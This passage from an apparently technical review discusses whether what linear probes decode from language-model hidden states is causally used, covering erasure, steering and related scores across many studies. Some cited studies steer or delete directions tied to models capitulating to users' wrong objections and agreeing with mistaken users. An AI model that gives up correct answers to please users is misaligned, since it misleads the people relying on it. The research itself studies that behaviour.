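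Erasure is harder still in pretrained models, whose hidden states are wider. Jiang fine-tuned Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M on parity and brackets, then deleted up to 256 of the 768 dimensions. On parity, the relative loss in accuracy was 0.71 for Pythia and 0.89 for Mamba, compared with 0.024 and 0.013 for deleting random directions. New probes fell to chance in only four of the 16 runs, so Jiang treats the losses as lower bounds on the loss from complete erasure.

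The effect of erasure also depends on the layer. On the bracket task, the probe for Mamba-130M was most accurate in the last of the model's 24 layers, where deleting the probe's direction lowered task accuracy by 0.7 percent. The same operation four layers earlier lowered it by 46.3 percent. In Pythia-160M and the larger Pythia-410M, the layer where the probe was most accurate was also not the most fragile, that is, the one where deletion lowered task accuracy most. The two layers were the same in Pythia-160M on parity and permutations, but the losses were small. These figures come from single deletions, so they measure how fragile a layer is and not whether the model needs the property there.

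### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

The scores that Canby and colleagues defined for edits of grammatical number also apply to erasure. A complete erasure should leave a probe undecided between singular and plural. If *p* is the probability that the probe gives to "plural", then

completeness = 1 − 2|*p* − 0.5|

Selectivity again measures how well the intervention preserves another property. It describes an intervention, whereas Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, from control tasks, describes a probe. Canby and colleagues combine completeness *C* and selectivity *S* into a single score, reliability, using the harmonic mean:

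reliability = 2*CS* / (*C* + *S*)

This mean is low if either score is low. For example, leaving a hidden state unchanged is perfectly selective but has a reliability near zero.

In BERT's last layer, iterative projection scored 0.33 for completeness, 0.78 for selectivity and 0.46 for reliability. Another erasure method did slightly worse. AlterRep uses the same probes as iterative projection but pushes the hidden state to the opposite value. It scored 0.83 for reliability, and the three methods based on a probe's gradient scored between 0.51 and 0.55.

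The low completeness of erasure doesn't necessarily mean that the information is still there. Canby and colleagues trained their scoring probes on ordinary hidden states, in which every subject is singular or plural. If erasure made such a probe predict "plural" with full confidence for every sentence, completeness would be zero even though the hidden states no longer distinguished singular from plural. A probe refitted to the erased states would correctly detect no difference. In the example with two copies, the old probe detects no difference but the refitted one does. A scoring probe trained only on ordinary states therefore can't replace the refit check.

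Canby and colleagues also measured how much each intervention reduced BERT's accuracy at choosing the right verb form, which was 98.6 percent without intervention. More reliable interventions generally reduced accuracy more, mostly because they were more complete. The gradient methods were exceptions. They reduced accuracy most at strengths beyond their most reliable setting, where they also badly disturbed the other property.

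Part of this trend follows from how the comparison is set up. An edit that turns singular into plural should make BERT choose the wrong verb, so accuracy can fall to zero, whereas erasing number should only reduce accuracy to chance, near 50 percent. A stronger edit also tends to be more complete and to affect the answer more, much as successive descent steps change both a probe's error and a model's accuracy. Canby and colleagues take the trend as support for their scores and don't claim that it proves BERT uses number.

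In May 2026, Khorasani and colleagues used the same scores to evaluate their method, which edits along the model's own logits. On similar sentences, the method's reliability was 0.87 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.89 in Pythia-70M. AlterRep scored 0.77 and 0.49, and two gradient methods scored between 0.42 and 0.61. These scores measure how well the edits work and don't show how much the model relies on the property.

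### What a large drop and a zero drop mean

What one can infer from a loss of accuracy depends on the refit check:

| | A new probe can only guess | A new probe still succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls far more than after random deletion | The model needs something in the deleted directions: the property or a correlate | The model needs the deleted directions, but perhaps not the property |
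| Accuracy stays the same | The model can do the task without linear traces of the property in that layer | Nothing follows about the property |

Even a large drop in accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses longitude or country. To distinguish them, researchers could erase longitude after subtracting each country's average, then check whether the model starts to misplace cities near borders but still places distant ones correctly. As with other edits, the erased hidden states would have to stay within their normal range.

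If accuracy doesn't drop after an attempt to remove a property, the model may still be using it, because linear probes can miss information that survives in nonlinear form. Jiang cites work in which a removal method blocked one kind of nonlinear probe but not another, so refitting a probe after removal cannot rule out every form in which the property might survive.

Later layers can also restore information erased from an earlier one. Elazar and colleagues erased the 12 part-of-speech tags from one layer of BERT at a time and trained new probes on the layers after it. When the input included the words themselves, the later probes lost only 6 to 13 points after erasure from one of the first seven layers, but 17 to 46 points after erasure from a higher layer. A later layer can presumably work out a word's part of speech again from the word itself, and a model might do the same with a city's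 longitude. If the model's accuracy then stayed the same, it might still rely on longitude when nothing is erased. Researchers can check for this by probing every later layer after the erasure, or by erasing the property from all of them.

Before testing longitude, researchers could also do as Rozanova and colleagues did and try to erase the answer itself, here the country, from the same hidden states by the same method. If the model still named countries correctly, the method would be too weak for an unchanged accuracy score after erasing longitude to mean anything. The results would be good evidence that the model names countries without using longitude if erasing the country sharply reduced accuracy, erasing position within the country left it unchanged, even for cities near a border, and no later layer had recovered that position.

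## Experiments in which it is known what the model needs

Erasing the country first is one way to check an erasure method. Researchers can run stricter tests by building the task themselves. If the answer depends on a property and a model answers new examples correctly, the model must use that property in some form. If the property varies independently of the answer and the model is always right, the model's answers cannot depend on the property. Researchers can then count how often a method gives the wrong result. These tests are less conclusive when a property is helpful but not necessary, because a model could solve the task with or without it.

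### A letter that has nothing to do with the answer

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained an LSTM on pairs of strings made of the letters a and b. The network had to decide whether both strings began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues then inserted the letter c after the first letter of some strings, following a different rule in each of four datasets, and trained a probe to detect whether a string contained c. Guessing would score about 50 percent:

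| Dataset | Strings that contain c | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | A random half | 90.3% |
| Uncorrelated | First strings that begin with a | 93.6% |
| Partial | First and second strings that begin with a | 91.1% |
| Full | Both strings, whenever the answer is "same" | 100% |

The network scored 100 percent on the task in all four datasets. In the noise dataset, c is useless for the task, so the network must have ignored it, yet the probe detected it nine times out of ten. The other three datasets are harder to interpret. In the full dataset, the network could look for c or compare the first letters, and the design does not show which it did. Even in the "uncorrelated" dataset, c identifies the first letter of the first string, so the network could have used c instead of that letter.

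Ravichander and colleagues also varied the size of the network from 10 to 600 units. Smaller networks did the task equally well but carried less information about c. They then tried to remove c by training the network against a second predictor of c. On the noise dataset, that predictor scored below 50 percent in the end, but newly trained probes still scored between 94.5 and 100 percent. Relying on the second predictor alone would have led to the wrong conclusion that c was gone, a mistake that Jiang's refit check guards against.

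A second set of experiments used pairs of English sentences, and the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Ravichander and colleagues selected 69,652 training pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the answer. They trained one network on these pairs and another on the same number of ordinary pairs, then probed both for tense. With one network design, the probe scored 82.8 percent on the network trained on past-tense pairs and 82.9 percent on the other. Across four network designs and three properties (tense, subject number and object number), the largest difference between the two networks was 2.6 points.

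Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. When one network started from random vectors, the tense probe's accuracy fell from 83.7 to 60.1 percent. That was still above the 50 percent expected from guessing, and it was again about the same whether or not tense varied in the training pairs. Some variation in tense probably remained in the pairs meant to have none, because the automatic procedure that labelled the tenses agreed with an existing set of labels only 89 percent of the time. It is also not known how much a network needs tense for the ordinary pairs.

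### Why a model encodes what it does not need at the moment

Earlier training cannot explain every property that a model encodes but does not use. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) studied why the hidden states of transformers trained from scratch to predict the next token would contain information that does not help with that prediction.

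Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its prediction errors at every position in a text. For the hidden state of one token at one layer, Rofin and colleagues distinguish three routes by which these errors can shape what it encodes. The direct route runs through the prediction of the very next token. The pre-cached route runs through predictions further on, which can draw on this hidden state through attention, the mechanism that carries information between tokens. The shared route bypasses this hidden state altogether: errors elsewhere change the weights, and the model applies the same weights at every position. The gradient of the total loss is exactly the sum of the three:

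∇*L* = ∇*L*(direct) + ∇*L*(pre-cached) + ∇*L*(shared)

To measure each route's influence on a feature, they took a probe's direction *w* from the finished model and compared the hidden state *h* at each stage of training with its final value *h*\*:

mismatch = ½ (*w* · *h* − *w* · *h*\*)²

A route has a positive influence if its share of the weight updates, summed over training, reduces this mismatch. Since *w* is unknown until training ends, each model had to be trained twice, with the same data in the same order.

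They applied this to a network that predicts legal moves in Othello. A disc counted as useful if flipping it would change which moves are legal next. The table gives 95 percent confidence intervals for the influence of each route:

| Route | Useful discs | Useless discs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

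Predicting the next move did not detectably lead the network to represent the useless discs, but the other two routes did. Probes could therefore read these discs too, though less well than the useful ones. The figures come from one network and cover only the 16 central squares.

Rofin and colleagues could also block the routes. In a small language model trained on children's stories, blocking the pre-cached route raised the prediction loss from 2.53 to 3.29, but probes still identified parts of speech about equally well, so simple grammar seems to arise without that route. In one artificial task that requires two steps of attention, models without the pre-cached route reached an accuracy of only 0.76, compared with at least 0.99 for the others. Retraining Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters, would have cost too much, so they instead deleted features and compared the effects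 on later tokens and on the next token. Features with an unusually high or low ratio between these effects were more often about code or the formal structure of text.

The same explanation could apply to cities. In "Tokyo is located in the country of", a model that processes text from left to right computes the hidden states for "Tokyo" before it processes the rest of the prompt. It may encode the longitude there because other texts go on to mention distances or time zones. A probe would then find a longitude that the model uses only for other questions.

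### Arithmetic with known steps

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, tested several methods on small transformers trained to do arithmetic with remainders. One network computed the remainder when *a*² − *b*² is divided by 113. It could have squared both numbers and subtracted, or multiplied *a* + *b* by *a* − *b*, which gives the same result. To find out which, they trained it further on new tasks. It learned to compute *a*² faster than an untrained network did, and *a* + *b* more slowly, which suggests that it squares the numbers.

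Their own method, circuit probing, freezes the network and searches one of its blocks for a small set of units whose output forms a separate cluster for each value of a variable. They measured how well these clusters identify the variable in new problems, then deleted the units to see whether the network's answers got worse. For comparison, they erased variables with LEACE and used a probe's gradient to edit hidden states toward a false value of the variable, as Tucker and colleagues had done. They also tried causal alignment, which learns which part of a hidden state to swap between two problems so that the answer changes as a hypothesis predicts. For instance, if the network squares its inputs, swapping in *a*² from another problem should produce that problem's *a*² minus the original *b*².

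| Test on the network computing *a*² − *b*² | *a*² | *a* + *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe's accuracy | 100% | 0% |
| Circuit probing's accuracy | 99% | 1% |
| Network's accuracy after erasure | 1.8% | 35.3% |
| Predicted answer after an edit that fools the linear probe | 1% | 1% |
| Predicted answer after a causal-alignment swap | 98% | 1% |

Erasure exaggerated the importance of *a* + *b*. When Lepori and colleagues erased this variable, the network lost nearly two thirds of its accuracy, even though it apparently does not compute *a* + *b* and linear probes could not read it. The probe-gradient edits made *a*², which the network does use, look unused. They changed the probe's reading of *a*² every time but produced the predicted answer in only about one in a hundred cases. The failure of such an edit is therefore weak evidence that a network does not use a variable.

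A second network had to ignore one of its inputs, depending on the task. Nonlinear probes could still read a variable computed from the ignored input. When Lepori and colleagues edited the hidden state to change what the probes read, the network kept its original answer in only about 2 percent of cases. Following a probe's gradient can therefore ruin a model's answers even if the task does not need the probed property, as may have happened to GPT-Neo under gradient ascent.

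The third network computed *a*² + *b*, which does not require *b*². Linear and nonlinear probes read *b*² with 100 percent accuracy, since anything that identifies *b* also determines its square. Circuit probing scored 54.9 percent, where chance is 50 percent. Erasing *b*² reduced the network's accuracy throughout training, though less by the end. Accuracy fell because removing all linear information about *b*² also damages the information about *b*. Causal alignment correctly found that *b*² had no effect. The same problem arises, less severely, with a city's longitude and country.

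Circuit probing also made an error. Deleting the units it had selected for *b*² destroyed the network's performance. Lepori and colleagues reasonably disregard this result because those units had already failed to identify *b*², but the deletion alone would have misled them. Causal alignment gave the best results here, but it needs a complete hypothesis about how the network gets from input to answer, and nobody has one for how a language model names countries.

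The third network also shows that probe accuracy can fail to track what a model learns. The network began to answer new problems correctly only late in training, and its accuracy on them rose steeply after epoch 10,000. But linear probes could read *a*² almost perfectly from near the start of training. Circuit probing's accuracy rose gradually and passed 90 percent shortly before the network's accuracy on new problems rose.

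### What the training data put into the model

In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) use the same robot programs on which they had earlier correlated probe scores with correct programs. They describe how the data arose with a structural causal model, a diagram of what determines what. The starting grid and the first command determine the next grid, that grid and the second command determine the one after, and so on. The language model sees only the first grid, the last grid and the commands. Because this process is known, Jin and Rinard can also test whether training on such data caused the model to represent the hidden grids in between.

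A probe's accuracy cannot answer this directly, because the probe also learns from the hidden grids through its own labels. Let acc(*A*, *B*) be the accuracy of a probe for the robot's state under command meanings *B*, in a language model trained on data produced under meanings *A*. With real meanings *M* and altered meanings *M*′, the contribution of the language model's training is

acc(*M*, *M*) − acc(*M*′, *M*)

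The second term would require training another language model, so Jin and Rinard replace it with acc(*M*, *M*′), which requires only another probe. If acc(*M*, *M*′) is at least as large as acc(*M*′, *M*), the new difference cannot overstate the contribution. They also require acc(*M*′, *M*′) to be at least as large as acc(*M*, *M*), so that the altered world is no harder to learn and read than the real one.

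They met both conditions by rotating the meanings of "turn right", "turn left" and "move". One assignment of names should be no easier than another for a model trained from scratch. They also replaced the final grid in the prompt with a copy of the starting grid, so the probes could not read the robot's final position from the prompt. Every kind of probe did better with the real meanings, so the training data had shaped the representations.

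The comparison also changed the ranking of results. A probe with one hidden layer scored about 52 percent on grids at stages never shown in training and 48 percent on grids at stages that were shown. But its lead over the score for the altered meanings was only about 4 points at the unseen stages, compared with 12 at the seen ones, so the higher score reflected less of what the language model had learned.

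Like the earlier comparison, this method cannot test whether the model uses the hidden grids. It would also be hard to apply to cities, because the spelling of a city's name often hints at its region. A world in which Osaka and Lyon had traded places would therefore be harder to learn than the real one.

### Puzzles with decodable rules

In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) studied a 27-million-parameter network that solves puzzles by repeatedly revising two hidden states, one updated more often than the other. In Sudoku, linear probes detected whether a cell's digit broke a rule with about 88 percent accuracy. Deleting the probes' directions had little effect on the network's solutions, about as much as deleting random directions. Setting the slower state to zero throughout lowered accuracy by 19.3 percentage points.

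Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the network does not causally depend on the decoded directions. That may be true of the individual directions, but their experiment is weak evidence about whether the network uses the properties themselves. They deleted single directions, and a new probe can usually still read a property after such a deletion. Probes trained with different random seeds also pointed in noticeably different directions (an average cosine of about 0.71), so no single direction is likely to capture everything about a property.

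The probes could also barely decode some of the properties. At the last step, the probe for whether a cell's digit was correct scored 82.5 percent, but the network gets about 82 percent of cells right, so always guessing "correct" would do nearly as well. The probe for whether a maze had a valid path scored 95.7 percent, but about 93 percent of the network's mazes had one. And although the rules of Sudoku determine the solution, a solver does not have to track which digits currently break them. So we don't know in advance whether a test should conclude that the network uses these properties.

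### From small tasks to large language models

A counterexample from a small network is enough to show that an inference is invalid. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), for example, reports that three properties could be decoded from a transformer trained on brackets, but the transformer used only one. It can also be a mistake to conclude that a model doesn't use a state because probes read it poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects, and found middle-layer states that affected the answer even though probes could barely read the count from them.

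The methods' error rates are much less likely to carry over to large language models. These models have wide hidden states and learn from text on many subjects, so they have more room for information that a given question does not need, and that information is more likely to help with other text. The results on network size and pre-caching suggest that a good probe score is even weaker evidence of use in such models. If large models also store more copies of a property, deleting one copy will more often make a used property look unused.

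Lepori and colleagues had a similar problem when they moved from arithmetic to pretrained models. In GPT-2 Small, deleting the units they had linked to a subject's grammatical number made the model worse at choosing between "is" and "are", while deleting as many random units did not. In the larger GPT-2 Medium, they found no set of units whose deletion substantially affected this choice, perhaps because several sets perform the same computation. They warn that their method can provide evidence that a real system performs a computation, but not that it doesn't.

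*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and Sinha, 2026) provides some direct evidence from a larger model, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The researchers studied a probe for true and false statements. They split the model's hidden states into thousands of features and ranked these by their weight in the probe and by their effect on the model's answer. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12 percent. Deleting features that ranked high on both changed up to 27 percent of answers, compared with 6 percent for features that mattered only to the probe and 1 percent for random ones. So the difference between what a probe reads and what a model uses also appears outside toy networks. But the task wasn't designed to require or exclude particular features, so the experiment can't give an error rate.

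Researchers could also test a large model by adding a property to its prompts that it doesn't need for the task. In the city experiment, they could put the word "red" or "blue" at random before each city's name and confirm that swapping the words does not change the country the model gives. They could then train a probe for the color on the city's hidden state and run the same descent, ascent and erasure as for longitude. If ascent on the color probe also destroyed the model's accuracy at naming countries, the collapse under ascent on the longitude probe would not be evidence that the model uses longitude.

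## Whether the directions that probes read best also change behaviour most

Planting an irrelevant colour in a prompt tests one probe on one task. Researchers can also compare many directions, layers and properties to see whether the ones that probes read more accurately generally affect the model's output more. If they did, a low probe error would be at least indirect evidence that the probed information influences the answer.

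Most of these comparisons use steering, which means adding a direction to the hidden states while the model produces its output:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

Here *v* is the direction and α is the strength of the push. *v* is usually the mean difference, the average hidden state of examples with a property minus the average of examples without it. Chen and colleagues' edits moved each city toward its own true coordinates, whereas steering applies the same push to every prompt, so it can't supply the right answer for each one.

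### A score based on the model's own output

The strongest evidence for a link comes from *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026). Billa tested up to 24 pairs of answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia" or "metal" and "wood", in each of five models. For each pair, Billa steered prompts toward one of the answers and recorded the largest rise in that answer's probability at any layer. Pairs that scored higher for how readable their answers were tended to show larger rises, with a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91.

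Billa computed the score without training a probe, by applying the model's own output head to the hidden states of earlier layers (the logit lens) and counting how often the right token had the highest logit. The score therefore measures how close a hidden state is to producing the answer. Steering in the last layers acts through the same output head, so a direction that the head maps to "Europe" will tend to raise both the score and the probability of "Europe". Billa gives much the same explanation.

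Trained probes were a poor guide to where steering would change the model's behaviour. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, they were more than 93 percent accurate at every layer, including early layers where steering had no effect. Steering at the layer where the probe was most accurate gave 87 percent of the largest possible effect for arithmetic, 40 percent for geography and 1 percent for sequences such as the days of the week.

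The correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 also depend partly on pairs whose score and effect are both close to zero. Without the pairs that scored below 0.1, the correlation stays between 0.84 and 0.93 in three models but falls to about 0.5 in the other two. Those two models have only 9 and 12 pairs left, too few to rule out chance. In a separate comparison across Gemma's layers, both quantities were near zero for most of the network and rose toward the end. Adjusting for layer number reduced that correlation from 0.78 to 0.51, but the adjustment assumes a steady change with depth, so it can't fully remove the effect of their shared rise in the late layers.

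A more basic problem for the city question is that the logit lens can score only properties that are themselves possible answers. When a prompt asks for Tokyo's country, "Japan" is a possible answer but Tokyo's longitude is not, so the score would measure how readable the country is.

### Choosing a layer by how well it separates examples

Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, used a score that doesn't require a single right token. They placed the training examples along the mean difference and measured how well the two groups separate:

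*d*′ = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / √((*s*₁² + *s*₂²)/2)

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the groups' average positions and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are their standard deviations. The researchers tested five behaviours, including agreeing with users who are wrong, in three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, steering at the layer with the highest *d*′ gave a median of 83 percent of the improvement available at the best layer. When they tried the three layers with the highest *d*′ and kept the one that did best on a separate set of questions, the median rose to 97 percent.

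Results vary widely around the median. In five of the 15 combinations of model and behaviour, steering at the highest-scoring layer worked as well as steering at the best one. For hallucination in Llama, it gave only 27 percent of the available improvement, and for agreement with users in the same model, it did slightly worse than no steering. A comparison with a randomly picked layer would be useful, because if most layers steer well, almost any rule will find a good one.

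Steering at three high-scoring layers also recovered most of the improvement when the models wrote free text (a median of 90 to 100 percent, depending on which tokens supplied the direction). But a response's position along the direction did not reliably predict whether steering would succeed on it. The link between readability and steering may therefore hold across layers but not across individual examples, and a claim about particular cities would concern individual examples.

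### Comparisons where the link is weak or reversed

Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, found no consistent link between probe accuracy and changes in behaviour in speech-recognition models. They measured how accurately probes predicted a speaker's sex, age or accent from each layer. They then shifted the hidden states of speakers from groups with many transcription errors toward those of groups with fewer, to try to reduce the errors.

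Bourrel and colleagues compared each layer's probe accuracy with the best reduction in errors from steering. For the speaker's sex in Whisper, the rank correlation was 0.004 when they steered with the mean difference and −0.29 when they used the probe's own direction, neither significantly different from zero. For age in HuBERT, it was 0.64. None of the 22 settings they retested lowered the share of wrong words by even 0.7 percentage points, so there was little improvement for probe accuracy to predict. Steering can also change a transcript without making it more accurate.

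Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, kept the layer fixed and varied the direction. Their directions range between the mean difference and one that separates the two groups as cleanly as possible:

*v* ∝ (Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹ Δμ

Δμ is the mean difference, Σ describes how the hidden states vary within each group, and *I* is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, *v* is the mean difference. When λ is small, *v* gives less weight to directions along which members of the same group vary a lot. Sadeghi and Becker compared all the directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

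On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, the best probes for truthfulness and sentiment scored 0.96 to 0.98, and the mean difference scored 0.60 to 0.89. Yet for truthfulness, the best probe direction steered only 21 to 64 percent as strongly as the mean difference. For sentiment, the two directions steered about equally well, and a direction between them did 27 to 56 percent better, although that advantage shrank or disappeared when probing and steering used matching texts. Across ten layers, three models and both concepts, in 59 of 60 combinations, the direction that steered best was closer to the mean difference than the direction that probed best.

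The earlier example suggests why. There, one number mixes longitude with a disturbance, another holds only the disturbance, and the best probe subtracts the second from the first. Eastern and western cities differ on average only in the mixed number, so the mean difference points along that number alone. Suppose the later layers also respond only to the mixed number. A push along the probe's direction then has only 71 percent of the effect of an equally long push along the mean difference, because part of it lowers the second number, which those layers ignore.

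Tiwari and colleagues studied features from a sparse autoencoder, each with its own direction and strength. The 16 features most aligned with the truth probe and the 16 to which the model's answer was most sensitive had two in common, where chance predicts 0.02. This overlap is small but far above chance, so the results are less clearly against a link than they first seem.

The sensitivity ranking didn't predict the effects of deletion any better, either. Deleting its top 16 features changed 5.4 percent of the answers, against 6.1 percent for the 16 features most aligned with the probe. Deleting a third set of 16, chosen partly by how strongly each feature was active, changed 17.6 percent, and deleting the probe's whole direction changed 18.1 percent. The direction therefore does affect the answer, but that doesn't mean the features closest to it in angle are responsible.

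### Three sources of error in a probe's prediction

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, derived an exact formula for the difference between a probe's prediction and the effect of an intervention. Their probe is a straight line, fitted across ordinary prompts, that predicts the log-probability of the right answer from the hidden state's position along a feature's direction. If the line's slope is 2, the probe implies that moving the hidden state one unit along that direction will raise the log-probability by 2.

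Let ρ be the change that the probe implies for an intervention, and α the intervention's actual effect to first order, calculated from the model's gradients. Then

ρ − α = *S* + *O* − *C*

*S*, the Stein residual, is the difference between the slope fitted across prompts and the model's sensitivity at each prompt, averaged over the prompts. It arises when the output's response is curved, so that a straight line fitted through many prompts is steeper or flatter than the average response to a small push.

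*O*, the omitted-variable term, appears when other parts of the hidden state vary with the probed direction across prompts but the intervention doesn't change them. Suppose the logit for Japan depends only on a country signal. That logit will still be higher for eastern cities on average, so a probe that reads only longitude will have a positive coefficient. A push that changes longitude but not the country signal won't change the logit, so the entire predicted effect will be wrong.

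*C*, the edit-gradient covariance, matters when an intervention makes a larger change on some prompts than on others. Suppose a feature has strength 2 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest, and each unit of it raises the output by 1, but only on prompts where the feature is active. Deleting the feature lowers the output by 2 on half the prompts, or by 1 on average. Multiplying the average change in the feature (−1) by the average sensitivity (0.5) gives a drop of only 0.5, and *C* accounts for the remaining −0.5. Steering makes the same change on every prompt, so *C* is zero.

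Guo and colleagues estimated these terms for four models, from GPT-2 to an 8-billion-parameter Llama. The median effect of a small push was only 2.8 to 4.6 percent as large as the probe's coefficient, while the medians for *S* and *O* were 0.4 to 0.9 times the coefficient. Guo and colleagues also checked which candidate feature had the largest steering effect in each of 28 combinations of model and task. Ranking the features by gradient put that feature first in 16 combinations, while ranking by the probe's coefficient did so in one.

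The sign of a probe's coefficient was also unreliable. It was opposite to the sign of the intervention's effect for 22 to 36 percent of the feature-task pairs, depending on the model. Guo and colleagues show, however, that sampling noise alone could produce that much disagreement. Among the 141 pairs where the coefficient and the effect were both clearly different from zero, 27 had opposite signs.

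The coefficient's sign can also depend on what else the probe reads. Guo and colleagues compared a probe that read a feature only at the prompt's final token with one that also read it at other tokens. The feature's coefficient at the final token had opposite signs in the two probes in 108 of 361 cases. Both probes were tested against the same push, so if the push had any effect in these cases, one probe predicted the wrong sign for it.

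This formula covers probes that predict the model's output, so it does not directly apply to a probe that predicts longitude. But its omitted-variable term describes the same problem that the shared directions for longitude and country cause.

### A significant direction without a detectable effect

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, studied models that give a correct answer and then switch to a wrong one when the user objects. They compared hidden states from cases where a model switched with cases where it held firm on the same question, and took the mean difference as the direction. In three models, they then deleted this direction at every layer and measured how often the model switched on new questions:

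| Model | Score of the direction (0.5 is guessing) | Switches before deletion | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

The direction in the smallest model scored above 0.580, the significance threshold that Aamir and Bin Adil obtained by shuffling labels, but deleting it had no detectable effect. In the largest Qwen model tested this way, deleting the direction prevented about a quarter of the switches.

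Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that how well a probe reads a direction predicts whether that direction affects the model's behaviour, but that the probe's statistical significance does not. The second claim is well supported, since a permutation test on a probe doesn't measure the model's behaviour. The first claim rests on three models. The interval for the smallest model includes a fall of 4.8 points, so the experiment can't show that its direction affects behaviour less than the direction in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen does. The Llama result is more informative because its interval excludes an effect that large.

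### When later layers undo a push

The effect of steering a model at one layer can fade before it reaches the output. In an early layer of the speech model Wav2Vec2, Bourrel and colleagues shifted the representations of male speakers' recordings toward those of female speakers. At the next layer, the share that a probe classified as female rose from 8.09 to 99.87 percent. At the last layer, the share was 40.56 percent, close to the 39.67 percent without steering. The steered model also made slightly more transcription errors.

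Later layers can add updates that cancel the push, which researchers call compensation. The push may also fade simply because the hidden state grows as layers add to it, making a fixed push relatively smaller, or because later layers encode the speaker's sex in a different direction. To tell compensation from these other causes, researchers could compare the updates that later layers add with and without the push. If the layers compensate, the push should change their updates in a direction partly opposite to its own.

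Later layers can compensate for a push at one layer, so a failed push is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use a property. Repeating the intervention in later layers helps, as Li and colleagues did when they edited Othello boards. Aamir and Bin Adil deleted their direction at every layer so that later layers could not write it back. Even a push that lasts to the final layer can have little effect on behaviour. In Whisper, steering toward the other sex raised the probe's reading at the last layer from 5.13 to 96.53 percent, but reduced the share of wrong words by only 0.237 percentage points.

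### Why the studies disagree

Differences between the scores explain much of the disagreement. Billa's score and Guo and colleagues' gradients both depend on how the model turns a hidden state into an answer, and both predicted the effects of interventions well. A trained probe's accuracy depends only on what the hidden state contains. This accuracy was almost equally high at every layer of Gemma, so it could hardly predict where steering would work.

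The result also depends on whether a study compares layers or directions within one layer. Across layers, readability and steering can improve together because late hidden states are closer to the answer. Within one layer, the best probe may have to cancel variation that the mean difference does not cancel, which is how the relationship could reverse for truthfulness. Even across layers the match is imperfect, since in some of Jiang's networks the most readable layer was not the one where deletion did the most harm.

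Tasks differ in how easily steering can change the answer. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models toward admitting they did not know the answer to a factual question. This raised the share of such admissions by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where the model's wrong answers had varied between attempts, but by only 2 to 5 points where it had repeated the same wrong answer. In most cases, random pushes that disturbed unrelated text as much as the steering did also had more effect on the unstable answers. A large steering effect may therefore reflect how nearly tied the model's possible answers were.

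These differences don't explain everything. Bourrel and colleagues used the same kind of probe and the same measure of errors throughout, but found a correlation near zero for sex in Whisper and 0.64 for age in HuBERT. Until researchers can predict which cases will behave alike, they can't use a good probe score for longitude to estimate the effect on country names.

### Successful steering and ordinary use

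Even a large, reliable steering effect does not show that the model uses the property when nobody intervenes. Billa averaged the hidden states of prompts whose answer was Paris, subtracted the average for prompts whose answer was London, and added the difference to a late layer of Gemma. The model then completed "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". But the difference contains everything that distinguishes the two sets of prompts, including the answer itself. The experiment therefore shows that changing a late hidden state can make the model output "Paris", but it does not show how the model normally works out where Big Ben is.

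A theorem by Guo and colleagues makes precise how the effect of steering along a direction can differ from a model's ordinary use of it. Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers, *a* and *b*, and *b* is zero on every ordinary prompt. One model's logit for an answer is *a*, and another's is *a* + 5*b*. The two models give identical answers to every ordinary prompt, so any probe score or correlation calculated from those prompts is the same for both. Steering along *b* changes only the second model's answer, even though neither model uses *b* to distinguish between ordinary prompts.

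Real directions are rarely so extreme, but a steering vector can also move several related properties at once. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate how happy, sad or frightening a story was after each sentence. Linear probes on the story's hidden states predicted the ratings, and steering toward an emotion changed them. The effects followed a map of the emotions with positive ones at one end and negative ones at the other. Steering toward happiness might therefore raise the happiness rating through general pleasantness, much as a push along longitude might act through the country.

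Deleting a direction comes closer to testing ordinary use, because it removes something the model itself put into the hidden state. The fall in switches in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen is therefore better evidence of use than any effect of pushing the model to switch, however strong the push. But the deleted direction may encode something that correlates with switching without causing it.

Steering can provide similar evidence if the size of the push matches differences that occur in ordinary prompts. For longitude, researchers could measure how hidden states change, on average, with each degree east among cities in the same country, so that the direction does not also capture differences between countries. A seven-degree push east would move Paris into Germany, so it should make a model that relies on longitude favour Germany over France. If the answer changes only after a sixty-degree push,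 the model responds to the direction but probably does not use it to decide which country Paris is in.
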